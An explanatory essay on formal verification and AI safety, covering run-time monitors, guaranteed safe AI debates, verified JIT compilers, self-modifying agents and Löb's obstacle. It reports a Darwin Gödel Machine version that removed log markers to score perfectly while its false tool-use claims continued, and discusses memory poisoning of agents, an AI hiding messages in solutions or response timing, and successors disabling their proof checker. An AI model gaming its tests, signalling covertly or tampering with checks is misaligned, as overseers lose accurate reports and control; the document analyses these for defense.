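For AI systems that give advice and leave the action to a person, *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proof-carrying output, in which the system delivers an answer, such as a tax calculation, with a proof that it complies with a published rule. The user checks the proof and, before acting, adds a cryptographic commitment to a public record that nobody can alter. The commitment fixes the question, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker without revealing them. If an auditor asks, the user discloses the originals, and neither side can substitute a different answer or falsely claim that the check came before the action.

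The method works only for rules that a program can decide. It doesn't cover free text or catch mistakes in the rule itself. It also doesn't check that the inputs are authentic, so a tax return based on a forged receipt would still have a valid proof.

An attacker can also reach an agent through its memory, since the agent may store a poisoned web page today and act on it next week. PerMIT, a system by Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), keeps such content away from the agent until someone confirms it. They proved in Lean that a value from untrusted memory reaches a sensitive tool only if the user, or a model standing in for the user, has approved that exact value for that exact tool. Unlike Ciliberto and colleagues, they also ran agents under their system, and no attack succeeded in a benchmark of poisoned memories.

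The approval has no time limit and is not tied to a purpose. If the user confirms a hotel's email address so that the agent can send the arrival time, the agent may later send something else to that address without asking again.

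## Can a proof cover effects in the physical world?

The travel contract dealt with bookings and balances, which a host can read from its own records. No record completely describes the tyres, weather and people that a car's controller has to deal with, so a proof about the car's effects needs a model of the world. The real road may not match that model.

### A simple controller in reserve

A machine's main controller is often too complicated to verify, especially if it is a neural network. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design that lets an unverified controller run the machine under the supervision of a verified monitor. The monitor switches to a simple, verified backup controller before the machine reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe. The backup is necessary because a moving car, for example, keeps moving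 when its software halts. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 45 m ahead. The advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor checks the car every 0.1 s. The backup controller only brakes, and the world model says that braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s². Before each interval, the monitor allows for the worst that the advanced controller could do:

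1. It accelerates for 0.1 s. The car covers 20 · 0.1 + ½ · 2 · 0.1² = 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s.
2. The backup then brakes to a stop, which takes 20.2² / (2 · 5) = 40.8 m.

The total is 42.8 m, so the monitor lets the advanced controller continue. For speed v, distance d, acceleration A, braking B and checking interval T, the test is:

`v·T + ½·A·T² + (v + A·T)² / (2·B) ≤ d`

The safety proof uses the condition `v² / (2·B) ≤ d`, which means the car can still stop in time. If the test succeeds, the condition will still hold at the next check, whatever the advanced controller does. If the test fails, the backup brakes, and braking preserves the condition. In our example, the car may be 42.99 m from the obstacle at the next check, moving at 20.2 m/s. The test now requires 43.6 m, so the backup takes over and the car stops 2.2 m short of the obstacle. The proof assumes nothing about the advanced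 controller except its maximum acceleration, so it would also hold for a hostile one.

If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the same manoeuvre needs 2.01 + 20.2² / 6 = 70.0 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about braking is false on this road.

A designer could use 3 m/s² in the proof, which would then cover both roads. But even in dry weather, the car could then approach an obstacle 45 m away at no more than 15.9 m/s, instead of 20.5 m/s. Ice would require an even lower value.

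### Checking the model during the drive

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks whether the physical world still fits a verified model. It uses the model to derive a test that checks whether the model allows each change from one sensor reading to the next. While every change passes, the theorem about the model applies to the real system, such as a car.

On the wet road, the backup starts to brake at 20.2 m/s. After 0.1 s the model allows a speed of at most 19.7 m/s, but the sensor measures 19.9 m/s, so ModelPlex reports a mismatch. By then the obstacle is 41 m away and the car needs 66 m to stop. The check is correct but too late, because weak braking can be detected only once the car brakes. The designer needs an earlier sign, such as a rain sensor that switches the monitor to the lower braking figure.

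Shielding applies a related method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described it in 2018. A shield uses a model of the environment to determine which actions are safe in each state, and blocks or replaces the others. It has to check far enough ahead. Suppose a program learns to control the valve that fills a tank, which drains at up to 2 litres a minute and must never run dry. Once the valve closes, it stays closed for three minutes, so the shield must prevent the program from closing it when the tank holds less than 6 litres. A shield that checked only one minute ahead would let the program close the valve at 3 litres, and the tank could be empty within two minutes.

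Nathan Fulton and Platzer combined learning with this kind of monitoring in 2018, in a simulation of a car that learns to follow the one in front. While the simulated world matched the verified model, the learner could choose only actions that the proof allowed, so even its early experiments could not cause a crash. They reported that the car kept the performance benefits of learning, which is more informative than the absence of crashes because that follows from the theorem. When the readings departed from the model, the guarantee lapsed, and the car tried to return to conditions that the model described. A simulation can't show how often real roads would depart from the model.

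### Proofs about the network itself

Other tools try to prove properties of the neural network, typically that it gives a particular photograph the same label if each pixel changes by at most 1 percent. There are far too many such changes to test individually, so the tools calculate with ranges of values, as the eBPF checker does.

Like the eBPF checker, a tool that uses only ranges does not record how two values are related, so it can fail to prove a property that is true. More complex shapes preserve some of the relations between neurons' values but take longer to compute.

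In 2017, a tool called Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Newer tools can verify some image classifiers with millions of parameters, for small regions around particular images. Large language models are far too large for these tools. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used testing tool, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is much too large to verify usefully. He adds that a proof would be irrelevant to the real network if it treated the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

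Proofs about small regions around individual photographs also don't show that the network will detect a pedestrian in every picture that contains one, which is what a car's owner most wants to know. Proving that would require a formal definition of that set of pictures, and nobody has one. The braking theorem avoids this difficulty because it refers only to the distance to the nearest obstacle. But if the network misses the obstacle, the monitor gets the wrong distance and lets the car keep driving.

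Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes another approach in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group automatically extracted the algorithm that a small network had learned for adding numbers, wrote it as a Python program and proved it correct in Dafny. Tegmark calls it a toy example.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind from cars to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. They would require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Their main reason is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

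*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general design with three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation can't happen or an upper limit on its probability. A monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong and, if it finds any, switches control to a trustworthy backup, as in Simplex.

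"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the possible versions of each part of a safety guarantee by how much safety they would give. For the world model, the lowest rank is having none. Above that are a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, then a model that experts have fully audited, and finally one formally derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for people to read. The ranking helps readers judge a claimed guarantee, because even a perfect proof guarantees very little if it is about a simulator that nobody can inspect.

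Many of these world models would have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose instead that the model list possible behaviours and that the verifier check that the specification holds for every one.

Suppose the car's model allows a pedestrian on the kerb to step out at any moment. If the pedestrian is 10 m ahead, the braking formula limits the car to 9.3 m/s on a dry road. At 1 m the limit is 2.5 m/s, about the speed of a jogger, so a car in a busy street would crawl past everyone on the pavement. To go faster, the designer has to assume that some pedestrians will stay where they are, and the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

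The guarantee can also take errors in the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe for n real steps with probability at least:

`(1 − ε)ⁿ`

If ε is one in a million and there are ten steps a second, this gives 96.5 percent for an hour but only 42 percent for a day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. That makes each proof easier, but 24 hours at 96.5 percent each still multiply to 42 percent. The odds over a whole day improve only if each renewal also corrects the model. Either way, someone still has to justify the value of ε.

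### Can the world model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that a proof covers symbols and not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 percent.

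Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about the three-part design. Someone would still have to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on the subject, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only requires a temperature to stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. This also answers part of Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. If the car's sensor puts the obstacle at 45 m and may be wrong by 1 m, the monitor can use 44 m and still let the car continue. If the sensor may be wrong by 3 m, the monitor must use 42 m and make the car brake.

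Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. It learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The example shows that a simple model can be useful when a mistake only loses a point, but a guarantee requires more, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error. Yu (2026) likewise warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe. For example, a model that assumes dry roads may be right on most days and still cause a crash when it rains.

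Some researchers hope to learn models whose errors they can measure. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a symbolic model for verification alongside its predictive model, and correct both as it meets new situations. The components already exist separately, but the combined system is a research proposal.

Ammann's reply did not persuade Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment below it, he calls the approach "vaporware" and writes that run-time monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The second remark seems wrong to me, since the braking theorem has a condition that only a monitor can check. But it is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", which many readers will take to mean that nothing can go wrong. Agustín Martínez Suñé, replying to Dickson, points out that the 2024 proposal does not depend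 on a zero failure rate, and that its specifications may contain probabilities.

Both sides use bridges as an example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since reduced failures to below 0.4 percent per decade. Dickson notes that bridge engineers' models give estimates, not guarantees. The history supports using explicit models with generous safety margins, but it does not show that formal proofs were needed.

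### The dispute over DNA

Companies sell machines that make DNA to order, and a customer could use one to make a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

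In a comment below Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never proposed to predict harm. A safety board would list permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse to make anything else. Checking a sequence against a list requires no knowledge of biology. The proof would then concern the machine's software and its protection against tampering, which is much closer to what verification has already achieved. It would not stop a customer from ordering several permitted pieces and joining them elsewhere, and the list would delay research on new sequences.

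Ammann suggests a more ambitious check, which would compare each protein of a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. She accepts that this would also exclude some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current methods. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a toxin may not need to enter a cell.

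Dickson's objection therefore fails against the list, but it does hold for one example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which an AI verifies that the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit, because nobody has a biological model that could support such a proof.

### Harm that depends on people

Dickson's other main example is a chatbot that must not misinform anyone. A genuine photograph can mislead out of context, so the specification would have to cover what each reader already believes and what they do with the answer. Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open. She would instead specify which states of a particular system are acceptable, such as a range of temperatures. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute for "harm" that works in normal situations can fail once a capable AI optimizes for it.

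An AI might also hide a message to people inside a solution that meets its specification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Sorting a list of numbers meets this requirement, since each list has only one sorted version. Planning problems usually have more than one valid solution. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits where uniqueness is impractical. One reader of her post adds that the AI could send information through the time it takes to answer, so the host would have to hide that time.

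### When a proof goes out of date

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible, partly because a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, as far as anyone can tell, and that a specification can require the AI to stay within them. This answer seems sufficient for cars and power stations, which do not depend on unsolved questions about gravity.

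Ordinary changes are a more serious threat. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars as they get used to the cars, so a safety assessment from the first year might not hold in the third. Brakes also wear out. A hostile producer can look for conditions the model omits and create them.

Dickson expects that guarantees will at best cover short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough and cites a version of Simplex for controllers that nobody can analyse. The monitor only has to check that the backup could still bring the machine to safety after the next step or two, and then repeat the check. The braking test, for example, looks 0.1 s ahead and then assumes that the backup takes over. The method requires a backup that can reach safety from wherever the advanced controller has brought the machine. A car can stop at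 the roadside, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI that has already published dangerous instructions.

A valid proof may also describe a machine that differs from the physical one. Dickson thinks buyers would need continuous physical inspections to rule out defects and hidden changes. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, but accepts that this works only if the hardware is trustworthy.

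### Which tasks are within reach?

Ammann limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic effects do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. Suppose 10,000 households each have a 10 percent chance of running a 2 kW kettle at a given moment. The expected demand is 2,000 kW, and if the households act independently, the chance that it exceeds 2,300 kW is less than one in a million. A grid controller could rely on that limit on most evenings. But if half the households put the kettle on when a football match ends, demand reaches 10,000 kW, so the proof needs a model in which people sometimes act together.

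Within these fields, the critics' arguments are weaker. Dickson himself expects proofs about approximate models to help make cars and drones safer, and Hatfield-Dodds considers formal verification valuable as one of several methods. The critics are right about open-ended tasks such as conversation, persuasion and judging new biology, where the proponents have no adequate model and sometimes say so. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite general AI to show that it is important. This is a fair criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's claim to have found the only path. It applies less to Ammann, who argues that many narrow applications could together protect power, water and computer networks from a dangerous AI.

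Dickson also predicted that AI would not be a major help with these problems until it was superintelligent. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, as the Signal project showed, but Dickson had already expected that improvement. He was more doubtful that AI would help with world models and specifications, and there is still little evidence on whether it can.

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest public test of the idea. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". It announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), and Ammann restated the aims in May 2026 in *Safeguarded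 AI*, the new programme thesis.

The programme now concentrates on tools that let many AI agents produce verified software and models, starting with applications in cybersecurity. Ammann gives two reasons for the change. First, AI has advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI systems to building tools that any capable model can use. Second, international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which matters because a gatekeeper can restrain only the AI systems that people choose to put behind it.

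The change was not a response to a failed physical demonstration, so it is not evidence that such guarantees are impossible. But ARIA also dropped a planned second call for projects that control physical systems, although existing projects will run to completion. Ammann still hopes to apply the work to energy, transport and medical devices later, verifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one system. The programme ends in 2027, and in May she had not decided whether to fund another round of applications before then.

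## Can software that rewrites itself keep a proved property?

A proof about a program can also become outdated when the program changes itself. The most common example is the just-in-time compiler, which translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Browsers use these compilers for JavaScript, and Linux uses them for eBPF programs. They produce new code too quickly for anyone to write a proof about each piece by hand.

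### Proofs about code that does not exist yet

Hoare's P{Q}R describes a fixed program text Q. A just-in-time compiler stores new instructions in memory as data and then jumps to them, so most of the instructions the processor runs did not exist when the proof was written.

Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* solved this problem in 2010 for a small compiler. Its input language has eight instructions, such as "subtract" and "swap the top two numbers". For "subtract", the compiler writes the bytes 2B 07 into memory, where they are just data until the processor jumps to them and runs them as code.

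One version of the compiler translates a piece of the program only when the program first reaches it. Until then, any branch to that piece is a call to the compiler. The compiler translates the piece and overwrites the call with a direct jump of the same length, five bytes. But the processor keeps copies of recent instructions in a cache, and may go on running the old copy after the compiler has changed the original.

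Myreen's solution is to treat code as part of the program's state, like a bank balance. In Hoare's notation, the text moves out of the middle and into the conditions:

`P and (Q is in memory and the cache has no outdated copy) { } R and (the same)`

Overwriting an instruction is then an assignment like any other, and the proof can account for it. In the model, the cache may refresh any or none of its contents before each instruction, and the proof must hold in every case. The model assumes only one kind of jump is certain to clear the cache, because Intel's manual is ambiguous about the others.

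The proof also requires that, throughout the run, every translated piece matches its source and every branch is either a call to the compiler or a jump to the right translated piece. Replacing a call with a jump preserves this condition. The resulting theorem covers every program in the input language. If a program finishes and there is enough memory for the generated code, the machine code finishes with the same result.

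The proofs for both versions of the compiler took about 4,500 new lines, on top of 8,200 that Myreen could reuse. In a test that computed a greatest common divisor, the generated code took 0.128 seconds and an optimized C program took 0.127. The test was a single small loop that leaves little to optimize, so it doesn't show that code from such a simple compiler would run about as fast as optimized C on larger programs.

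*Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) presents an earlier logic that treats changing code as a set of blocks that may overlap in memory. Whenever the processor starts running at an address, one of the blocks for that address must be stored there. As Myreen points out, this logic ignores the cache, does not prove that programs finish, and has no complete just-in-time compiler among its examples.

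Later projects verified more realistic compilers. Myreen and Davis verified a Lisp runtime of 7,500 lines of machine code, including a just-in-time compiler, and used it to run a theorem prover. Browser compilers also speculate, for example by assuming that a variable will always hold an integer and returning to slower code if the assumption is wrong. Barrière, Blazy and colleagues proved such optimizations correct in *Formally Verified Speculation and Deoptimization in a JIT Compiler* (2021), but did not cover the final step to machine code. Their later prototype, described in *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, covers that step by running CompCert, with its existing proofs, inside the just-in-time compiler.

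### The compilers inside Linux

The eBPF checker examines a program before the kernel compiles it, so a compiler bug can turn a correctly accepted program into dangerous machine code. Over six years, Linux developers fixed 82 compiler bugs that produced wrong code, according to *Eliminating bugs in BPF JITs using automated formal verification* (Nelson, van Geffen and colleagues, 2020).

One bug they found themselves was in the compiler for 64-bit RISC-V processors. Suppose a program subtracts 5 from 3 using 32-bit arithmetic. eBPF fills the upper half of the 64-bit register with zeros, so the result should be 4,294,967,294, but the RISC-V instruction fills the upper half with ones because the 32-bit result is negative. If the program then shifts the register right by 32 places, the eBPF checker calculates 0, but the register holds 4,294,967,295. A hostile program could use this number as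 an array index and reach memory about 4 GB past the end of the array.

Another bug was in the compiler for 32-bit x86. The compiler wrote an instruction with one byte for a constant that needs four, so the processor would read the first three bytes of the next instruction as the rest of the constant.

The team's tool, Jitterbug, requires that for every eBPF program and input, the machine code produce the same output and the same sequence of memory accesses and function calls as the program. Nobody can test every program, but these compilers translate one instruction at a time, so it is enough to prove that each instruction's translation preserves the match between the eBPF state and the processor's state, and that the code before and after the program is correct. An automatic solver proves each instruction's translation in 9 to 61 seconds on average, depending on the processor.

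*Specification and verification in the field* (Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jitterbug found 16 previously unknown bugs in five compilers already in use. (The team's slides say more than 30, which seems to include 15 from an earlier tool.) The team also wrote and verified a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V, which shipped with Linux 5.7. That took ten months, including work on Jitterbug itself, and each existing compiler took a few more weeks.

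These proofs cover versions of the compilers written in a special language. People translated the existing compilers' C code into that language by hand, and someone has to update the translation whenever the C code changes. The proofs also assume that the eBPF checker is correct, which it has not always been.

### Proving the generator or checking its output

Myreen and Jitterbug prove the generator correct once, for all its output. This suits a just-in-time compiler because it adds no delay while the program runs. If the generator is a large language model, nobody can prove that all its programs will be safe, so the host has to check each one, as RockSalt and VeriWasm do. The same applies if a program written by such a model writes its own replacement.

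### Updates that must pass a checker

Suppose an AI agent maintains the bank's payment program and replaces it every five minutes. The bank imposes these conditions:

1. The first version meets the specification S.
2. A new version replaces the old one only if the proof checker accepts a proof that it meets S.
3. The checker, S and the program that installs updates never change.

Every version then meets S, no matter how many updates there are or who writes them. Without proofs, small risks would accumulate with each update, as they do across the components of a large program.

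The third condition is the hardest to guarantee. If version 5 can write to the checker's memory, it can install a checker that accepts everything, and version 6 can then run without a valid proof. A verified kernel can prevent this by giving the payment program no capability for that memory. Alternatively, S can require that the program never modify the checker. Each version then leaves the checker intact for the next, so the argument works by induction. Kernel protection seems safer because it doesn't depend on every version's proof.

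The proof must also cover the data that the old version passes to the new one. Suppose the old version stores a balance of 100 euros as 10,000 cents, and the new version reads the number as euros. Each version may be correct by itself, but the new one would approve a payment of 9,997 euros from that account. The bank must therefore also prove that the new version reads the stored data as the same amounts.

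Finally, S has to remain the right specification. If the bank raises its fee from 3 to 5, a program can still meet the old specification while letting a payment of 97 reduce a balance of 100 to −2. The installer could accept a new specification automatically if it implies the old one. For example, `amount + 5 ≤ balance` implies `amount + 3 ≤ balance`. But "make no payments" also implies the old specification, so an untrusted agent could use this rule to shut the service down. Lowering the fee would call for a looser specification, which the owner would have to approve.

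Anything that S leaves out can change with each update. In *Vero*, agents that replaced a project's algorithm satisfied every specification but made the program less efficient. Over hundreds of updates, such losses could add up without any proof failing.

A digital signature would show only where an update came from. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only under certain bitcoin-related conditions.

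### The Gödel machine

The bank's installer requires each new version to be safe, but not to be better than the last. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is the quantity the machine should maximize. The search continues until it finds a replacement program and a proof of this statement:

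`expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search`

The machine then runs the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof search. For example, doubling the speed of part of the search is a provable improvement if the machine has enough time left to benefit.

Schmidhuber proved that each such change is the best available in a certain sense. Before making a change, the machine must prove that doing so is worth more than continuing to search, which includes the option of finding a better replacement later. If waiting were worth more, that statement would be false, and the machine could not prove it from consistent axioms that describe the world correctly.

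Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Programmers improve software all the time on the evidence of tests, so Schmidhuber seems wrong to argue that this limit should not worry us on the grounds that people could not do much without a proof either.

The Gödel machine also protects less than the bank's installer. Its successor does not have to search for proofs, and the guarantee covers only the utility function. If that function rewards the number of payments and omits the balance limit, a provably better successor may overdraw accounts.

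To compare switching with waiting, the machine may have to reason about changes that it or its successor will make based on later proofs. It then needs some reason to believe that the conclusions of those proofs will be true.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that:

`if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P`

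The formula □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". Anyone who trusts T believes this for every P, but T itself can prove it only for statements that it can already prove outright. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which limited the verified proof checkers in an earlier section:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "P is false". Then T′ proves that T does not prove P.
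3. If T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

### Why a prover cannot approve its own copy

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for self-modifying AI, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose agent A acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it wants to replace itself with a faster agent B that follows the same rule:

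1. Before it builds B, A must prove in T that everything B does will be safe.
2. A can't go through B's actions one by one, because it doesn't know which ones B will choose.
3. A does know that B takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
4. To conclude that b really is safe, A needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every possible b.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions that it can already prove safe. A would have to prove that every possible action is safe, including those B should reject.

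A can easily prove that a payment of 120 from a balance of 100 is unsafe. But A can't prove that B will never find a proof that the payment is safe, because that would amount to proving that T is consistent. A therefore can't approve B this way, even if B is an exact copy of A.

The obstacle does not affect the bank's installer. The payment program decides by comparing two numbers, so a proof about it never has to mention what the program can prove. The installer relies on a proof checker, but the people who set it up assume that the checker's logic is sound, so no version of the program has to prove it. The agent may use any method to search for proofs, and may improve that method without limit, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. The drawback is that the checker and its logic stay fixed unless people decide to change them.

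### Ways round the obstacle

Other proposals let the agent approve a successor that makes its own judgements. The simplest gives each successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. With an update every five minutes, the hundred levels would last 8 hours and 20 minutes. The owner could start with a billion levels, so running out need not be a practical problem. But an agent still can't approve a successor that uses the same system, and two agents on the same level can't rely on each other's proofs.

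Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method that replaces the level with a number κ whose value the system does not specify. If a successor proves a statement about κ, the agent may infer the same statement about κ − 1. The agent and its successor can then use the same system. This method suits goals such as "nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps", but not every goal has that form.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P" in the theorem prover HOL4, and extended it to systems that replace themselves. They had to assume that extremely large infinite sets exist, which HOL4's usual axioms can't prove. A host that uses the method depends on those assumptions.

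Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, gives a program probabilities for mathematical statements instead of certainty and, roughly speaking, lets it rely on its own later probabilities. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so they don't cover a particular action such as a bank's next payment. The computation is also far too slow for practical use.

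### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the requirement for proofs. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, although the language model it calls stays the same. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of working versions, not just the best one, and chooses the next version to modify from that archive.

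After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Luck can't plausibly explain gains this large, although choosing the best of many versions inflates a score somewhat. The agent found useful changes, such as better tools for editing files, without having to prove that they would help.

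But the tests guarantee very little about rare failures. A new version that breaks an important rule once in 10,000 tasks would pass a test of 200 tasks 98 percent of the time. The owner could limit the total risk of accepting such a version across all updates to 5 percent by allowing 2.5 percent for the first update, half as much for the second, and so on. The first update would then have to complete about 37,000 tasks without a violation, and the tenth about 99,000. Even this limit holds only if the tasks resemble real use and the program doesn't behave differently during testing.

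In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from claiming to have run tools that they had not run. They used special markers in the agents' logs to detect false claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, and the false claims continued. The bank's third condition is meant to prevent this failure, which happened because the program could change part of its own test.

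Tests and proofs can also work together. The installer could require a proof that each new version still meets S, then use benchmarks to choose the best of the versions that pass. The agent would no longer have to prove that a change is useful, the Gödel machine's most difficult demand. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* supports using proofs to keep every revision consistent with early requirements. But selection by benchmark makes gaps in S more dangerous, because it favours any change that raises the score, even if the change causes harm that S does not rule out.
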